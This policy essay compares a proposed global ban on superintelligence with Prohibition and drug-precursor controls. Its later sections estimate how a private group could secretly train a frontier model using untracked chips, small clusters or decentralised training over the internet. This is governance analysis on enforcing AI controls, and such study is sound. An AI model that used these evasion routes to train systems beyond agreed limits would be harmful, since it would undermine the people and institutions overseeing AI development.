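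Alexander distinguishes two ways a regulation can do harm. It can deprive people of the thing it restricts, and its enforcement can expand police power or provoke dangerous evasion. The ban on cocaine did both. It brought raids without warning, street searches and drug-sniffing dogs at airports, and it led to Mexican cartels and Colombian paramilitaries. American law also controls Xanax, an addictive anxiety medicine, but with very different results. The factories that make it and the pharmacies that buy it must register with the government and submit to inspections, and the pharmacies record each sale in a database that doctors can consult. A month's supply still costs about $14. The system annoys doctors and patients and sometimes causes shortages, but most people outside the trade hardly notice it.

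Plan A would treat AI chips in much the same way. Chip factories, their customers and the data centres that house the chips would register and accept inspections, and customers would need permission to resell. Data centres that trained models would have to publish basic facts, such as the size of their training runs, and prove that they were running the code they claimed. Eventually either the United States or China could halt the chips remotely. Alexander thinks this would be easier than policing Xanax factories because there are fewer chip factories and bigger companies own them. He guesses that the plan would raise chip prices by a few per cent, while the price of a given amount of computing currently falls by 30 per cent a year. He also estimates that chip-making would go from about the middle of American industries to the 95th percentile in how annoying their regulation is. This estimate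 is very rough, since he put chip-making's current position at the 40th percentile and a chip expert he consulted put it at the 20th.

The comparison with uranium shows that a ban on superintelligence does not have to rely on catching users and dealers, a point the argument from alcohol tends to miss. Governments could license chips, as they license medicines, and forbid their use to develop superintelligence. Legal supply would also meet much of the ordinary demand, since hospitals and banks could still buy AI services without turning to smugglers.

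But controls on medicines have not always worked. Registered American manufacturers, distributors and pharmacies supplied the opioid painkillers that began the country's overdose epidemic, and inspectors had the records to see it. Registration lets a government track goods, but officials still have to act on what they learn. Chips also last for years, unlike a month's supply of tablets, so the government would have to track each one through several owners.

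Alexander's argument also supports a slowdown more strongly than a permanent ban. Under Plan A, companies that cooperate can continue towards more powerful AI, and countries that join receive a share of the compute. A permanent ban offers neither incentive, so a company or government that wanted superintelligence would have less to lose by cheating. The same chip rules could therefore meet more resistance under a ban.

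### Whether control of chips reaches every user

The main objection to the uranium comparison is that AI chips have many more uses than enriched uranium. The former American adviser who tried and failed to find a technical way to single out dangerous uses of AI chips makes this argument. In large quantities, uranium that contains enough uranium-235 has two main uses, bombs and electricity, so a government can watch the uranium and the power stations and leave everyone on the electricity grid alone. Because AI chips serve many purposes, as other computer chips do, the adviser argues that nobody could control them as tightly as some advocates propose without a large intrusion on the privacy and freedom of all people and industries.

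A 2026 *Foreign Affairs* essay, in Minval Politika's Russian version, raises the same difficulty and adds that nuclear material is easier to track. States built nuclear weapons and still control them tightly, whereas private companies with strong commercial motives build AI and are spreading it through almost every part of the economy. The essay also warns that the analogy credits nuclear governance with successes that experts still dispute. Even ControlAI, which wants a ban, describes computing power as a dual-use resource and says a country would harm itself by restricting it alone.

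Alexander responds that AI chips are very different from the ones in phones and laptops. He puts the price of an H100 at about $40,000, so a cheaper device does not contain one. Ordinary devices mostly lack the fast memory and connections that training needs. Plan A estimates that training one frontier model on consumer hardware would take 5 to 10 per cent of the world's phones and computers. On this view, regulators can police a few data centres without policing everyone's laptop.

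Astral Codex Ten readers debated the point in the comments on the essay. One called AI chips "omni-use", meaning that they are somewhat improved versions of things billions of people already own. Another replied that a law can restrict that improvement, and that regulators draw arbitrary lines all the time. A third predicted that manufacturers would design chips just below any line, developers would buy those instead, and officials would then widen the rule until it covered nearly every computer.

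American export controls have already moved some way in that direction. After the government restricted sales of the most powerful AI chips to China in 2022, Nvidia designed slower versions that fell just within the limits. The government tightened the rules in 2023, and they then also covered the RTX 4090, a graphics card that Nvidia sold to gamers. Nvidia responded with a slightly slower card for China. So data-centre and consumer chips do differ, but the most powerful ones are hard to separate, and the government had to move its limits. It did not go on to restrict ordinary computers, as the third reader feared. But it was only trying to limit sales to certain countries, whereas a ban on superintelligence would have to maintain its limits everywhere.

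The adviser's objection is mainly about telling uses apart, so being able to tell the chips apart does not settle it. The same H100 can run a lawful chatbot and later train a forbidden model. Yudkowsky and Soares concede that checking what existing chips are being used for would be a challenge, but not an insurmountable one. In *Can a technology really be stopped?* they add that the quality of verification would determine how much AI activity could continue. Without a reliable way to distinguish uses, governments could either monitor customers more closely or forbid harmless work along with the dangerous kind.

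How many people the intrusion would affect depends on what data centres sell. Someone who asks an approved chatbot a question is in roughly the position of a person on the electricity grid, because the question cannot turn the chips to another purpose. A customer who rents the chips can run any program on them, so inspectors would have to know something about that customer's work. The adviser's claim about all people is therefore too broad, but many companies, universities and laboratories do rent chips. Aguirre thinks simple measurements of chip activity would be enough, with no access to a customer's data or models, although the adviser's fruitless search is evidence against that.

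The adviser fears that whoever controlled the world's chips could use them to make an authoritarian government permanent. Alexander thinks such fears ignore the controls people already live with. He notes that in January 2026 the Trump administration required chipmakers to check their customers' identities, certify the physical security of buyers' sites and submit chips to outside laboratories for testing, and that few people complained. However, these rules accompanied sales of certain chips to China, and none of them gave a government a switch to stop a domestic data centre. Plan A would eventually give two governments such a switch. In *Isn’t this handing too much power to governments?*, Yudkowsky and Soares answer that their treaty would also forbid governments to build superintelligence, and that it would intrude on ordinary people no more than nuclear controls do. This addresses the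 danger of a state monopoly on superintelligence, but officials could still abuse a power to switch off other people's computers.

Both sides expect the gap between specialised and ordinary chips to narrow. Plan A would consider taxing or redesigning consumer chips if production were on course to reach about twice its present level. Alexander expects that in the mid-2030s at current growth rates, and sooner if AI sets off an economic boom. Several of his readers objected strongly to home computers with built-in limits on what their owners may run, and one doubted that such limits were possible, since graphics and AI rely on the same kind of mathematics. In *But you’re advocating control of how many advanced AI computer chips*, Yudkowsky and Soares accept a limit for now of perhaps eight unmonitored H100s per person, which few people would notice because nine would cost at least $270,000.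 They also admit that the need for enormous computing power will not last forever, because people studying existing models could find more efficient methods. ControlAI illustrates the speed of such progress with GPT-2, which OpenAI built in 2019 for perhaps $43,000. Training an equivalent model now costs about $73.

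## What alcohol and drug bans did to supply, use and harm

Economists and historians who have tried to measure the effects of alcohol and drug bans disagree about how far the bans failed, though the comparison with an AI ban rests on the belief that they did. Americans probably drank much less than before in the first years of Prohibition and somewhat less in the later ones. A few controls on drug ingredients cut use by a third or more until producers found a way around them.

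### What Prohibition banned

The Eighteenth Amendment to the American Constitution, in force from January 1920 until December 1933, prohibited making, transporting, selling, importing and exporting "intoxicating" drinks. In the Volstead Act, Congress defined these as drinks with 0.5 per cent alcohol or more. This stunned brewers, who had expected to keep selling beer of moderate strength.

Neither law prohibited drinking. The Volstead Act forbade possession but exempted liquor that people kept at home for themselves, their families and their guests, so people could keep drinking what they had stocked before 1920. Doctors could prescribe alcohol, and churches could use wine. Growers could sell grape concentrate, which customers mixed with water and fermented at home.

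The legal alcohol trade collapsed under Prohibition. Jack Blocker (2006), in *Did Prohibition Really Work?*, counts 1,300 breweries making full-strength beer in 1916 and none ten years later. The number of distilleries fell by 85 per cent, and most of those left made little but industrial alcohol. Nine in ten legal retailers disappeared. Small producers took over the remaining production of alcoholic drinks, reversing the usual course of industrialisation.

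Enforcement was weak from the start. The amendment gave the federal government and the states joint power to enforce it. The Anti-Saloon League, which had led the campaign, expected the states to do most of the enforcement, so it did not insist on a large federal force, but many states did as little as they could. Prohibition is therefore evidence about the effects of a strict law with few people to enforce it.

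### How much Americans drank

Illegal sellers paid no tax, so there are no records of how much they sold. Miron and Zwiebel (1991), in *Alcohol Consumption During Prohibition*, inferred it from deaths, mental health statistics and crime figures that tend to rise and fall with drinking, such as deaths from cirrhosis of the liver and arrests for drunkenness. Suppose that in years with good tax records an indicator $y$ follows consumption $c$ roughly as

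$$y = a + bc$$

Those years give estimates of $a$ and $b$, and consumption in a year without records is then $(y-a)/b$. Using this kind of reasoning, Miron and Zwiebel estimated that drinking fell at first to about 30 per cent of its pre-ban level, then rose to 60 or 70 per cent within several years. They estimated that it was about the same just after repeal as in the last years of the ban, and returned to roughly its pre-ban level over the following decade.

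Cirrhosis deaths and drunkenness arrests are imperfect measures of drinking. A damaged liver can partly recover, so cirrhosis deaths fall soon after people stop drinking, but renewed heavy drinking may take years or decades to kill. Cirrhosis deaths could therefore understate drinking in the later years of Prohibition. Arrests also depend on how willing police are to make them. Using several indicators reduces these errors but does not remove them.

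Blocker's figures look better for Prohibition. Americans of drinking age drank an average of 2.6 US gallons of pure alcohol a year before the ban and 1.2 after repeal, when tax records resumed. His figures may differ from Miron and Zwiebel's partly because he starts from 2.6 gallons, the highest level since the Civil War.

It is harder to say how much of the fall Prohibition caused. Deaths from cirrhosis and alcoholism were already dropping steeply in the late 1910s, when many states had their own bans and the federal government had stopped distilling to save grain for the war. *Alcohol Prohibition and Cirrhosis* (Dills and Miron, 2003) found that state bans had very little effect on cirrhosis deaths, though federal measures before 1920 may have contributed to the early decline. *The Effect of Alcohol Prohibition on Alcohol Consumption* (Miron, 1999) found that Prohibition had a modest overall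 effect on drinking and may even have increased it. This is consistent with Miron's earlier work with Zwiebel, which estimated how much people drank, not how much they would have drunk without the ban.

Miron offered three possible explanations for such a small effect. Drinkers may not have cared much about price, although many earlier studies suggest they did. The ban may have made alcohol more attractive. Or prices may not have risen much, because bootleggers could dodge regulations and taxes cheaply. He found some support for this last explanation in the data.

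Blocker thinks Prohibition also changed habits for a generation. In 1939, 42 per cent of Americans told pollsters they did not drink, and consumption did not pass its pre-Prohibition peak until the early 1970s. Poverty during the Depression must explain some of this, but drinking stayed below the peak through the prosperous 1950s. In a note to Skeptic's reprint, *Did Prohibition Really Work?*, he wrote that newer research had not weakened his confidence in the paper's core argument.

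The repeal of Prohibition is poor evidence that the ban had failed to reduce drinking. In 1928, when speakeasies and gangsters were already well known, voters elected Herbert Hoover, who supported Prohibition. Blocker argues that the Depression changed their minds, because a legal liquor industry could provide jobs and tax revenue.

### Deaths after repeal

The end of the ban is a better test of its effects than the beginning, because repeal left the choice to states and often to counties. Some places allowed alcohol while others stayed dry, so researchers can compare them year by year. *Infant Mortality and the Repeal of Federal Prohibition* (Jacks, Pendakur and Shigeoka, 2021) found that infant deaths rose by 4.0 per cent in counties that allowed alcohol and by 4.7 per cent in neighbouring dry counties, presumably because people crossed the county line to buy it. Together these increases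 imply 26,960 additional infant deaths. The harm may also have lasted, since *Later-Life Mortality and the Repeal of Federal Prohibition* (Jacks, Pendakur and colleagues) found that people born in wet states in the 1930s had death rates 3.3 per cent higher between 1990 and 2004.

Repeal also saved lives. Jacks, Pendakur and Shigeoka's *Urban Mortality and the Repeal of Federal Prohibition* finds that deaths from accidents other than car crashes fell by 11.6 per cent in cities that allowed alcohol. That category includes accidental poisoning, and the paper links the fall to the end of adulterated drink. Some of the poison came from industrial alcohol. The law required manufacturers to add toxic chemicals to it so that nobody would drink it, and bootleggers who stole it did not always remove them.

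These results separate two effects that the argument from Prohibition usually combines. Illegal alcohol was more dangerous per glass, as opponents of bans say, but people drank less. Jacks and colleagues judge that repeal probably harmed public health on balance, at least in the short term, because infant deaths rose by more than accidental deaths fell. For the deaths they counted, the benefit of less drinking under Prohibition apparently outweighed the extra danger per glass.

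Their calculations leave out much of the damage from crime. In an earlier version of the paper on cities, Jacks and colleagues reported that homicides fell by 14.7 per cent after repeal. The summary of a later version, which uses new data on annual deaths, omits this result, so it may not have held up. Smuggling and bootlegging flourished in the 1920s and clogged the courts with drink cases. Blocker doubts that Prohibition created organised crime, which continued after 1933, but Prohibition did give criminals a large new source of income.

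Scholars who reject the idea that Prohibition simply failed do not necessarily recommend another ban. According to *What Are the Policy Lessons of National Alcohol Prohibition*, later experience suggests that partial prohibitions can bring substantial health benefits with acceptable social harm and without much enforcement. Blocker thinks a ban that allowed beer and light wine might have survived.

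### Beer, spirits and poison

According to the iron law of prohibition, a ban leads sellers to move to stronger products, and alcohol sellers did so under Prohibition. Beer had overtaken spirits as Americans' main source of alcohol in the decades before 1920. Under Prohibition, beer consumption fell sharply, while spirits consumption rose again after three quarters of a century of decline.

Prices help to explain why. The economist Irving Fisher, who supported Prohibition, had collected retail prices to show that it was working. Thornton used the same prices against him in his paper for the Cato Institute. The price of beer had risen by more than 700 per cent, brandy by 433 per cent and spirits by only 270 per cent. Relative to beer, then, spirits cost less than half what they had before:

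$$\frac{1 + 2.7}{1 + 7} \approx 0.46$$

Thornton attributed this to whisky's smaller bulk. Fisher's prices are hard to reconcile with Miron's suggestion that prices rose little. Both could be partly right if prices were high at first and fell as the black market grew, or if Fisher's quotations came from places where alcohol cost more.

Critics and defenders of Prohibition disagree about whether people drank more spirits than before. Thornton says they did. The economist Clark Warburton made an early attempt to estimate illegal consumption in *The Economic Results of Prohibition* (1932), and he also concluded that spirits drinking rose somewhat while beer drinking fell steeply. Blocker says spirits never regained their earlier volume. Since all of them had to estimate an unrecorded trade, the shift from beer toward spirits is much better established than an absolute rise in spirits drinking.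 A drinker who replaced several beers with one whisky might have taken in less alcohol overall, though probably faster.

Wine fits the iron law less well. It has much less alcohol for its bulk than whisky, yet Americans drank more of it during Prohibition. Grape concentrate was legal and cheap, so people could make wine at home without smuggling anything, and this mattered more than wine's bulk.

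### Cutting off an ingredient: methamphetamine in 1995

Police can also restrict a drug by targeting its precursors, the ingredients that become part of the finished drug's structure. In the 1990s the usual precursors of methamphetamine, a powerful stimulant, were ephedrine and pseudoephedrine, which drug companies also put in cold and asthma medicines. Some American chemical companies knowingly sold large quantities to traffickers, and in mid-1995 federal agents moved against them. Action against these companies is the closest drug parallel to controlling AI chips, because both target the sellers of something that illegal producers need and cannot easily make themselves.

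Dobkin and Nicosia (2009), in *The War on Drugs*, tracked what happened next in California. The price of methamphetamine tripled, and its purity fell from 90 per cent to 20 per cent as dealers diluted it. Amphetamine-related hospital admissions fell by half, admissions for drug treatment by 35 per cent, and methamphetamine use among people under arrest by 55 per cent. Hospital admissions for heroin, cocaine and marijuana did not change, which suggests that few users switched drugs and makes a general shift in drug habits an unlikely explanation for the declines. They found no evidence that property or violent crime fell substantially during the shortage.

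The disruption did not last. The price returned to its old level within four months, and purity, arrests and admissions were close to their earlier levels within eighteen. According to a US Office of Justice Programs summary of a Drug Enforcement Administration paper, traffickers recovered by using substitute precursors and diverting shipments from other distributors at home and abroad, even though the Swiss, Czech and Indian governments were helping to stop the trade.

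A new federal law on precursors also came into force in 1995, and other researchers credit it with a very similar fall of 48 per cent in Californian hospital admissions. The two sets of results may partly reflect the same event, so it is hard to say how much of the fall came from closing companies and how much from the rules that made them harder to replace.

This episode fits the iron law poorly, because the drug became weaker as enforcement became harsher. Concentrating a drug makes it easier to smuggle, but the easiest response for a dealer who cannot get enough of it is to dilute it. Controls on ingredients can therefore reduce potency for as long as the shortage lasts.

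### Which controls on ingredients worked

The methamphetamine case was unusually successful at first, but other controls on precursor chemicals have also worked. Giommoni, Stuart Jepsen and Murray (2025), in *Does Regulating Drug Precursors Affect Illicit Drug Markets?*, reviewed 26 studies of 37 interventions and judged 14 of them effective. Both shutdowns of rogue suppliers worked, the 1995 case and one in Mexico in 2007, as did five of the ten rules on wholesale trade. Only seven of the 25 rules on shops and pharmacies had an effect, often just on the number of small laboratories.

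American limits on cold medicines containing pseudoephedrine, which is used to make methamphetamine, had a narrow effect. In *Are supply-side drug control efforts effective?*, Dobkin, Nicosia and Weinberg (2014) used the different dates on which states introduced the limits to estimate that the limits closed 36 per cent of methamphetamine laboratories. The drug's price and use did not change detectably. The laboratories that extracted pseudoephedrine from tablets supplied too little of the market for their closure to matter, while large producers bought it in bulk elsewhere.

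Freylejer and Orr, whose work Giommoni and colleagues discuss, calculated that the controls more than doubled the cost of making methamphetamine in the United States, but that imports cancelled 62 to 83 per cent of the price rise that would otherwise have followed. Near the border, the share coming from Mexico rose from about 60 per cent to between 75 and 85 per cent. Jeffrey Singer, a doctor at the Cato Institute who opposes drug prohibition, says traffickers developed more potent and efficient methods after the American limits of 2006. He is right that they changed methods, but the change began before 2006, and he gives no evidence that the limits alone made the drug stronger.

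Strict rules can also change who runs the trade. The Czech Republic tightened its limits on precursor chemicals when small-scale cooks supplied most of its methamphetamine. *The Identification of Precursor Regulation Impact on the Methamphetamine Market* (Petruželka and Barták, 2020) found no clear reduction in arrests or poisonings, but organised and foreign criminals became more involved. Traffickers bought the chemicals in neighbouring countries with looser rules.

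Rules that removed an ingredient producers could not easily replace worked much better. A 1989 American law on chemicals used to make drugs was followed by a 93 per cent rise in the price of heroin and a 40 per cent fall in its purity, and the disruption lasted two to five years. In 2006 the United States restricted sodium permanganate, which cocaine makers use. The price of cocaine then doubled, and the share of Americans who had used the drug in the past year fell by 32 per cent. Use had barely recovered about seven years later. Giommoni and colleagues suggest that heroin and cocaine makers have fewer substitute chemicals than methamphetamine makers and cannot relocate as easily.

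The cocaine result is so large that it needs more support than it has. Giommoni and colleagues point out that every country gets its cocaine from South America, so a real shortage should have shown up in Europe and elsewhere, and they ask researchers to check. Seven of the 26 studies also had a high risk that an unrelated event had affected their results.

Chips resemble the successful cases in some respects, since so few firms make them and nobody has a ready substitute. Methamphetamine makers who lost their suppliers found new ones within months, which a country cut off from advanced chips probably could not do. However, making methamphetamine uses up ephedrine, so a shortage quickly reached users, while chips can be reused after training a model. A ban would therefore have to deal separately with the chips developers already owned.

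### Why fentanyl is harder to stop

Synthetic opioids, chiefly fentanyl, are probably the hardest drugs to suppress. Giommoni and colleagues cite 74,702 American deaths from synthetic opioid overdoses in 2023. Deaths fell sharply in 2024, for reasons researchers still dispute. Users seek the same effect from fentanyl as from heroin, but fentanyl is around fifty times as strong by weight.

This strength protects smugglers. Suppose, with invented figures, that a courier charges $20,000 to carry a kilogram of either drug across a border, that a kilogram of heroin makes 20,000 doses, and that a kilogram of fentanyl makes a million. The cost of smuggling per dose is

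$$\frac{\$20{,}000}{20{,}000} = \$1 \qquad \text{against} \qquad \frac{\$20{,}000}{1{,}000{,}000} = \$0.02$$

If tighter border checks double the courier's fee, a dose of heroin costs a dollar more and a dose of fentanyl two cents more, which gives traffickers another reason to switch to fentanyl. *Socioeconomic and psychosocial determinants of substance misuse* notes that fentanyl is also cheaper to produce. Heroin is made from poppies, which need land, farmers and a growing season, while a chemist can make fentanyl in a room from chemicals that industry produces for other purposes.

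Mexican criminal organisations make most of the fentanyl that Americans use, so there are relatively few makers at present. Supply is hard to stop because many others could replace them and the ingredients keep changing. Chemists can buy the chemicals used to make a precursor, called pre-precursors, or design a new precursor solely to evade the law. One such chemical, alpha-phenylacetoacetonitrile, exists because governments had restricted a methamphetamine ingredient that is easily made from it. After the United Nations placed two main fentanyl precursors under international control in 2017, makers switched to others, and the UN added three more substances in 2022.

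It is unclear whether controls on ingredients can work against fentanyl. Giommoni and colleagues found no study of synthetic opioids that met their standards, and every intervention they reviewed dated from 2010 or earlier. Experience with methamphetamine suggests that a well-chosen restriction might cause a shortage, but probably a short one.

Fentanyl's rise is the best modern evidence for the iron law. Fentanyl largely replaced heroin in the region around Philadelphia, Baltimore and Washington, according to *Changes in Stimulant Use Over Time*, as it did in British Columbia. Suppliers seem to have caused most of the change by selling fentanyl as heroin or mixing the two, and many users would have preferred not to have it. This still fits the iron law, because sellers gain from a compact product whatever buyers want.

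But the iron law explains the direction of the change better than its timing. The United States banned heroin in the 1920s, and pharmaceutical companies had known how to make fentanyl since about 1960, but fentanyl took over the illegal market only in the 2010s. Besides enforcement, cheap chemicals and traders willing to mail them abroad must have mattered. Stimulants raise another doubt, because methamphetamine and cocaine in the same region became stronger while becoming cheaper and easier to find. Growing supply can therefore raise potency too.

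### Why evasion was easy in some trades and hard in others

Strong demand made evasion possible in all of these markets, but it does not explain why only some suppliers recovered. Californians presumably wanted methamphetamine as much in the summer of 1995 as they had that spring, but many went without. Demand did guarantee a reward for whoever restored the supply. Around 2000, by an official US estimate, $100 of ingredients could make methamphetamine worth $1,000. With profits that high, a temporary tripling of prices soon attracts new suppliers, provided they can get the ingredients.

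How easily producers could get their ingredients made the biggest difference to how much a ban disrupted supply. Nobody could ration the sugar, grain and yeast that bootleggers used, because every household bought them. Methamphetamine makers depended on ephedrine from a few wholesalers, so closing those companies badly disrupted production for several months. Cocaine makers had fewer substitutes for their ingredients, and the disruption to their production seems to have lasted for years.

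The number of producers mattered mostly at the stage of supply that police targeted. American officials closed more than a third of small methamphetamine laboratories without making the drug scarcer, because larger producers were ready to replace them. Closing one or two chemical suppliers, however, affected everyone who depended on them. The number of people who can do the last step, whether cooking a drug or improving an AI model, is therefore a bad guide to how easily a ban could cut off supply.

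Whisky and fentanyl survived bans partly because they are compact. Beer fared worse because it is mostly water, and selling it in quantity takes big vats, a lot of grain and a fleet of lorries. Under Prohibition, all 1,300 breweries stopped making full-strength beer, and bootleggers never came close to replacing their output, even though enforcement was weak and customers were paying eight times the old price. People who cite Prohibition to show that bans cannot work are generalising from whisky to alcohol as a whole.

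## Whether private groups could train a frontier model out of sight

The larger an illegal model is, the harder it would be for a private group to train in secret. Matching the largest models of 2025 would take roughly 600 times as much computing as training a model just over the MIRI treaty's limit of 10^24 operations.

### Chips, electricity and money

The largest AI data centres are too big to overlook. *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026), by the American research group Epoch AI, lists a site in New Carlisle, Indiana, first in November 2026. Amazon and Anthropic's chips there can draw about 1,037 megawatts. Colossus 2, which belongs to Elon Musk's AI company, led in September and is now second with about 946 megawatts. The city of San Diego uses about 800 on average. Epoch AI infers many of these numbers from the cooling equipment visible in satellite pictures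 and expects four in five of its estimates to be within a factor of 1.4 of the truth, so the order of the top two is uncertain.

The record for computing power at one of these sites rose from 80,000 H100-equivalents in August 2024 to 300,000 in June 2025, and Epoch AI finds that it has doubled about every seven months. The biggest sites cost tens of billions of dollars to build, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub*.

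A company does not use a whole site for one training run, so a secret developer could manage with less. Epoch AI's comparisons imply that the largest runs of 2025, such as the one for Musk's Grok 4, took about 6 × 10^26 operations. The number of chips needed is

$$N = \frac{C}{s \times u \times t}$$

where $C$ is the total number of operations, $s$ the chip's rated speed, $u$ the fraction of that speed a real run achieves and $t$ the time in seconds. With H100s rated at 10^15 operations a second, a typical 30 per cent achieved and 100 days of running, the answer is

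$$\frac{6 \times 10^{26}}{10^{15} \times 0.3 \times 8.64 \times 10^{6}} \approx 230{,}000$$

Less precise arithmetic could cut that number, perhaps by half. At $40,000 each, 230,000 H100s would cost about $9 billion. They would use about 280 megawatts, more than a third of San Diego's average electricity use.

Published training costs are much lower because they include only electricity and the part of the chips' working life that each run uses up. EA Crux Project's *Compute (AI Capabilities)*, a compilation of published estimates, gives $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 of 2023 and $191 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. These costs have grown 2.4-fold a year since 2016, and would pass $1 billion by 2027 if that continued. Anthropic's chief executive has said that single runs are already approaching that figure, according to BlockEden.xyz's *Covenant-72B* (2026), a post by a blockchain company.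 Leading open-weight models are cheaper, but Alexander wrote on Astral Codex Ten that the 2026 ones cost more than $100 million.

An illegal group would pay more than these figures. Lawful developers can rent chips for a few months or reuse them for many models, but a secret group would probably have to buy its own and might use them only once. It would also have to pay for experiments, because developers test many ideas before the final training run. OpenAI spent about $3 billion on training compute in 2024, many times the cost of any single run at the time.

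A rich individual or a large criminal organisation could afford to train a smaller model. At the same 30 per cent of rated speed, a thousand H100s would take about five months to perform the 4 × 10^24 operations that went into DeepSeek-R1, which is four times the treaty's limit. The chips would cost around $40 million and use little more than a megawatt, an ordinary load for a factory.

Public tracking would not find such a cluster. Epoch AI mostly limits its list to sites that should reach about 100 megawatts, enough for some 80,000 H100s, and says that smaller ones are harder to find. It works from satellite pictures, building permits and company announcements, and most of the builders it tracks are not hiding. But inspectors enforcing a ban could also demand sales records, which matter more for a small cluster because it might look like any other warehouse from above.

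### The firms that make the equipment

Sales records would be useful because so few firms make the equipment. Nvidia designs most AI chips, though Google and Amazon design their own, and Huawei is the main Chinese designer. TSMC makes nearly all advanced AI chips produced outside China. Alexander's *Introducing Plan A* (Astral Codex Ten, 2026) names only two other factory owners that matter, Intel in the United States and SMIC in China. The chips need a special fast memory that comes almost entirely from SK Hynix and Samsung in South Korea and Micron in the United States. Chip factories also depend on ASML's circuit-printing machines.

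Each chip and its memory must also go into a single package, and a shortage of TSMC's capacity for this work held back the whole industry in 2026, according to Hart (2026), *Chip-Smuggling Indictment Highlights Nvidia's Supply Chain and Export Challenges*. A private group would therefore have to replace several firms at once, and Huawei's experience suggests that it would fail. Huawei is one of the world's largest technology companies and has the Chinese government's backing, yet Epoch AI's *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute* describes its 2025 output as too small, too defective and too thinly spread among developers for frontier training. An illegal developer would have to get Nvidia's chips instead of making its own.

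Controlling chip factories would not affect chips that people already own. At the end of 2025 the world had the equivalent of about 15.7 million H100s, counting only Nvidia's, Google's and Amazon's chips, and Epoch AI reports that Google's chips alone added another 2 million in the third quarter of 2026. The AI Futures Project estimates in Plan A that governments could trace 98.5 per cent of existing chips, since most sit in giant data centres that are hard to hide and customer records would show where most of the others went. The remainder would be about 235,000 H100-equivalents, roughly what a frontier run needs. A government might gather enough of these for such a run. A private group could hope for only a small part, but that part could still be a thousand chips, which is less than half of 1 per cent of the remainder.

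### Training on scattered machines

A group might combine machines in many places over the internet instead of gathering chips in one place. *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (2025) distinguishes distributed training, in which one developer splits a run between its own sites, as OpenAI did for GPT-4.5, from decentralised training, in which many independent parties contribute machines.

Large companies may turn to distributed training because they are running out of electricity. If past trends continue, the biggest AI supercomputer of June 2030 will need 9 gigawatts, more than any existing industrial site, according to *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025). Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI's power problem?* describes how a company could spread a 10-gigawatt run over a dozen sites thousands of kilometres apart. This would do little to hide the run, since each site would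 still be enormous and dedicated fibre-optic cables would connect them.

Decentralised training is the version that resembles bootlegging. Its main technical difficulty is slow connections. In ordinary training, each chip works on a different portion of the text, then all of them share their proposed changes to the weights before starting the next round. Chips in a data centre do this over very fast cables, but home users typically upload about 60 megabits a second. Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025) works out what would happen if someone trained DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model with 671 billion weights, over such connections in the ordinary way. Training takes about 235,000 rounds, and in each round a machine must send and receive a 32-bit number for every weight:

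$$235{,}000 \times \frac{2 \times 671 \times 10^{9} \times 32}{60 \times 10^{6}} \text{ seconds} \approx 5{,}000 \text{ years}$$

Researchers have since found ways around this. Douillard and colleagues showed in 2023 that machines can work alone for up to 500 steps before sharing results, with only a small loss of quality. Developers can also round the numbers heavily or send only the largest changes. Some divide the model among the machines, so that a computer with little memory can hold a small piece. Epoch AI judges that combining these methods makes training at the frontier's scale technically feasible, but the methods waste computation. Extrapolating from tests on eight groups of machines, Epoch AI suggests that 10,000 groups might need six times as many operations as a single data centre to reach the same quality.

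The largest decentralised training run reported as finished produced Covenant-72B, a model with 72 billion weights, in March 2026. The technical report, *Covenant-72B* (2026), describes a network that anyone could join. BlockEden.xyz's *Bittensor's SN3 Bets the Network on a Trillion-Parameter Training Run* (2026) reports that the network trained the model on 1.1 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words) and had more than 70 participants. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, counts about 20 participants in *ImportAI 449* (2026), each with eight of Nvidia's B200 chips. The two counts may differ because participants came and went. On Clark's figures, the network had about 160 of these data-centre chips, which are too expensive for most hobbyists.

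Training a model of this type takes about six operations per weight for each token, which gives

$$6 \times 72 \times 10^{9} \times 1.1 \times 10^{12} \approx 4.8 \times 10^{23}$$

Covenant-72B used 0.08 per cent as much compute as a 2025 frontier run, so Alexander's figure of about 0.1 per cent is sound. It also matches Epoch AI's December 2025 estimate that the largest decentralised runs were about a thousand times smaller than frontier runs. But frontier runs have recently grown about fivefold a year. If that trend continued after 2025, Covenant-72B used only about 0.03 per cent as much compute as the largest run of the same month.

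| Training run or limit | Operations | Share of a 2025 frontier run |
|---|---|---|
| Pluralis-8B, mostly home computers, 2026 | 2.6 × 10^22 | 0.004% |
| INTELLECT-1, decentralised, 2024 | 6 × 10^22 | 0.01% |
| Covenant-72B, decentralised, 2026 | 4.8 × 10^23 | 0.08% |
| MIRI treaty's upper limit | 10^24 | 0.17% |
| DeepSeek-R1, in data centres | 4 × 10^24 | 0.7% |
| Threshold of the American bill's pause | 10^25 | 1.7% |
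| Largest runs of 2025, in data centres | about 6 × 10^26 | 100% |

The quality of Covenant-72B reflects its size. It scored 67.1 per cent on a widely used test of general knowledge, close to the score of Llama 2 70B, which Meta released in 2023. Clark thought people would have been pleased with it in 2023 or 2024 but called it a bit old-fashioned for 2026. The MIRI treaty would have required approval and monitoring for the model, which would not have exceeded the treaty's upper limit. In April its backers planned a model with a trillion weights.

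The computation used in decentralised training runs has grown about twentyfold a year since 2020, much faster than that used in frontier runs. Epoch AI calculates that decentralised training would catch up in five and a half years if both trends held, but doubts that they will, because the networks would need vastly more machines. The largest volunteer computing project so far, Folding@home, which simulated proteins for medical research, peaked at 2.43 × 10^18 operations a second, enough for about 2 × 10^25 operations in 100 days. A training run of that size would match the scale of GPT-4 and exceed both the treaty's upper limit and the American bill's threshold. Bitcoin's network is larger still, with about $30 billion of equipment. The same money spent on AI chips could pay for a run of 3 × 10^27 operations, well beyond the largest of 2025. Given these precedents, Epoch AI thinks decentralised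 networks could grow 30- to 3,000-fold but will probably not reach the frontier this decade.

Neither precedent was secret, though. Folding@home attracted volunteers through publicity, and Bitcoin attracts miners by paying them in a currency that anyone can trade. An illegal training network would need to recruit just as widely, so the police could easily join it. A small network of trusted members would be much harder to infiltrate but would have far fewer chips. Decentralised training therefore threatens a limit like the treaty's, which a modest network could exceed, more than it threatens a ban on matching the leading companies. Epoch AI similarly concludes that such projects will limit how small a model regulators can control by watching data centres.

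### Phones and home computers

A network could also draw on the world's billions of ordinary phones and computers. Plan A estimates that training one frontier model would take 5 to 10 per cent of them, which implies several hundred million devices. Alexander concedes that the Chinese government might barely manage to enlist that many, but it could not do so secretly.

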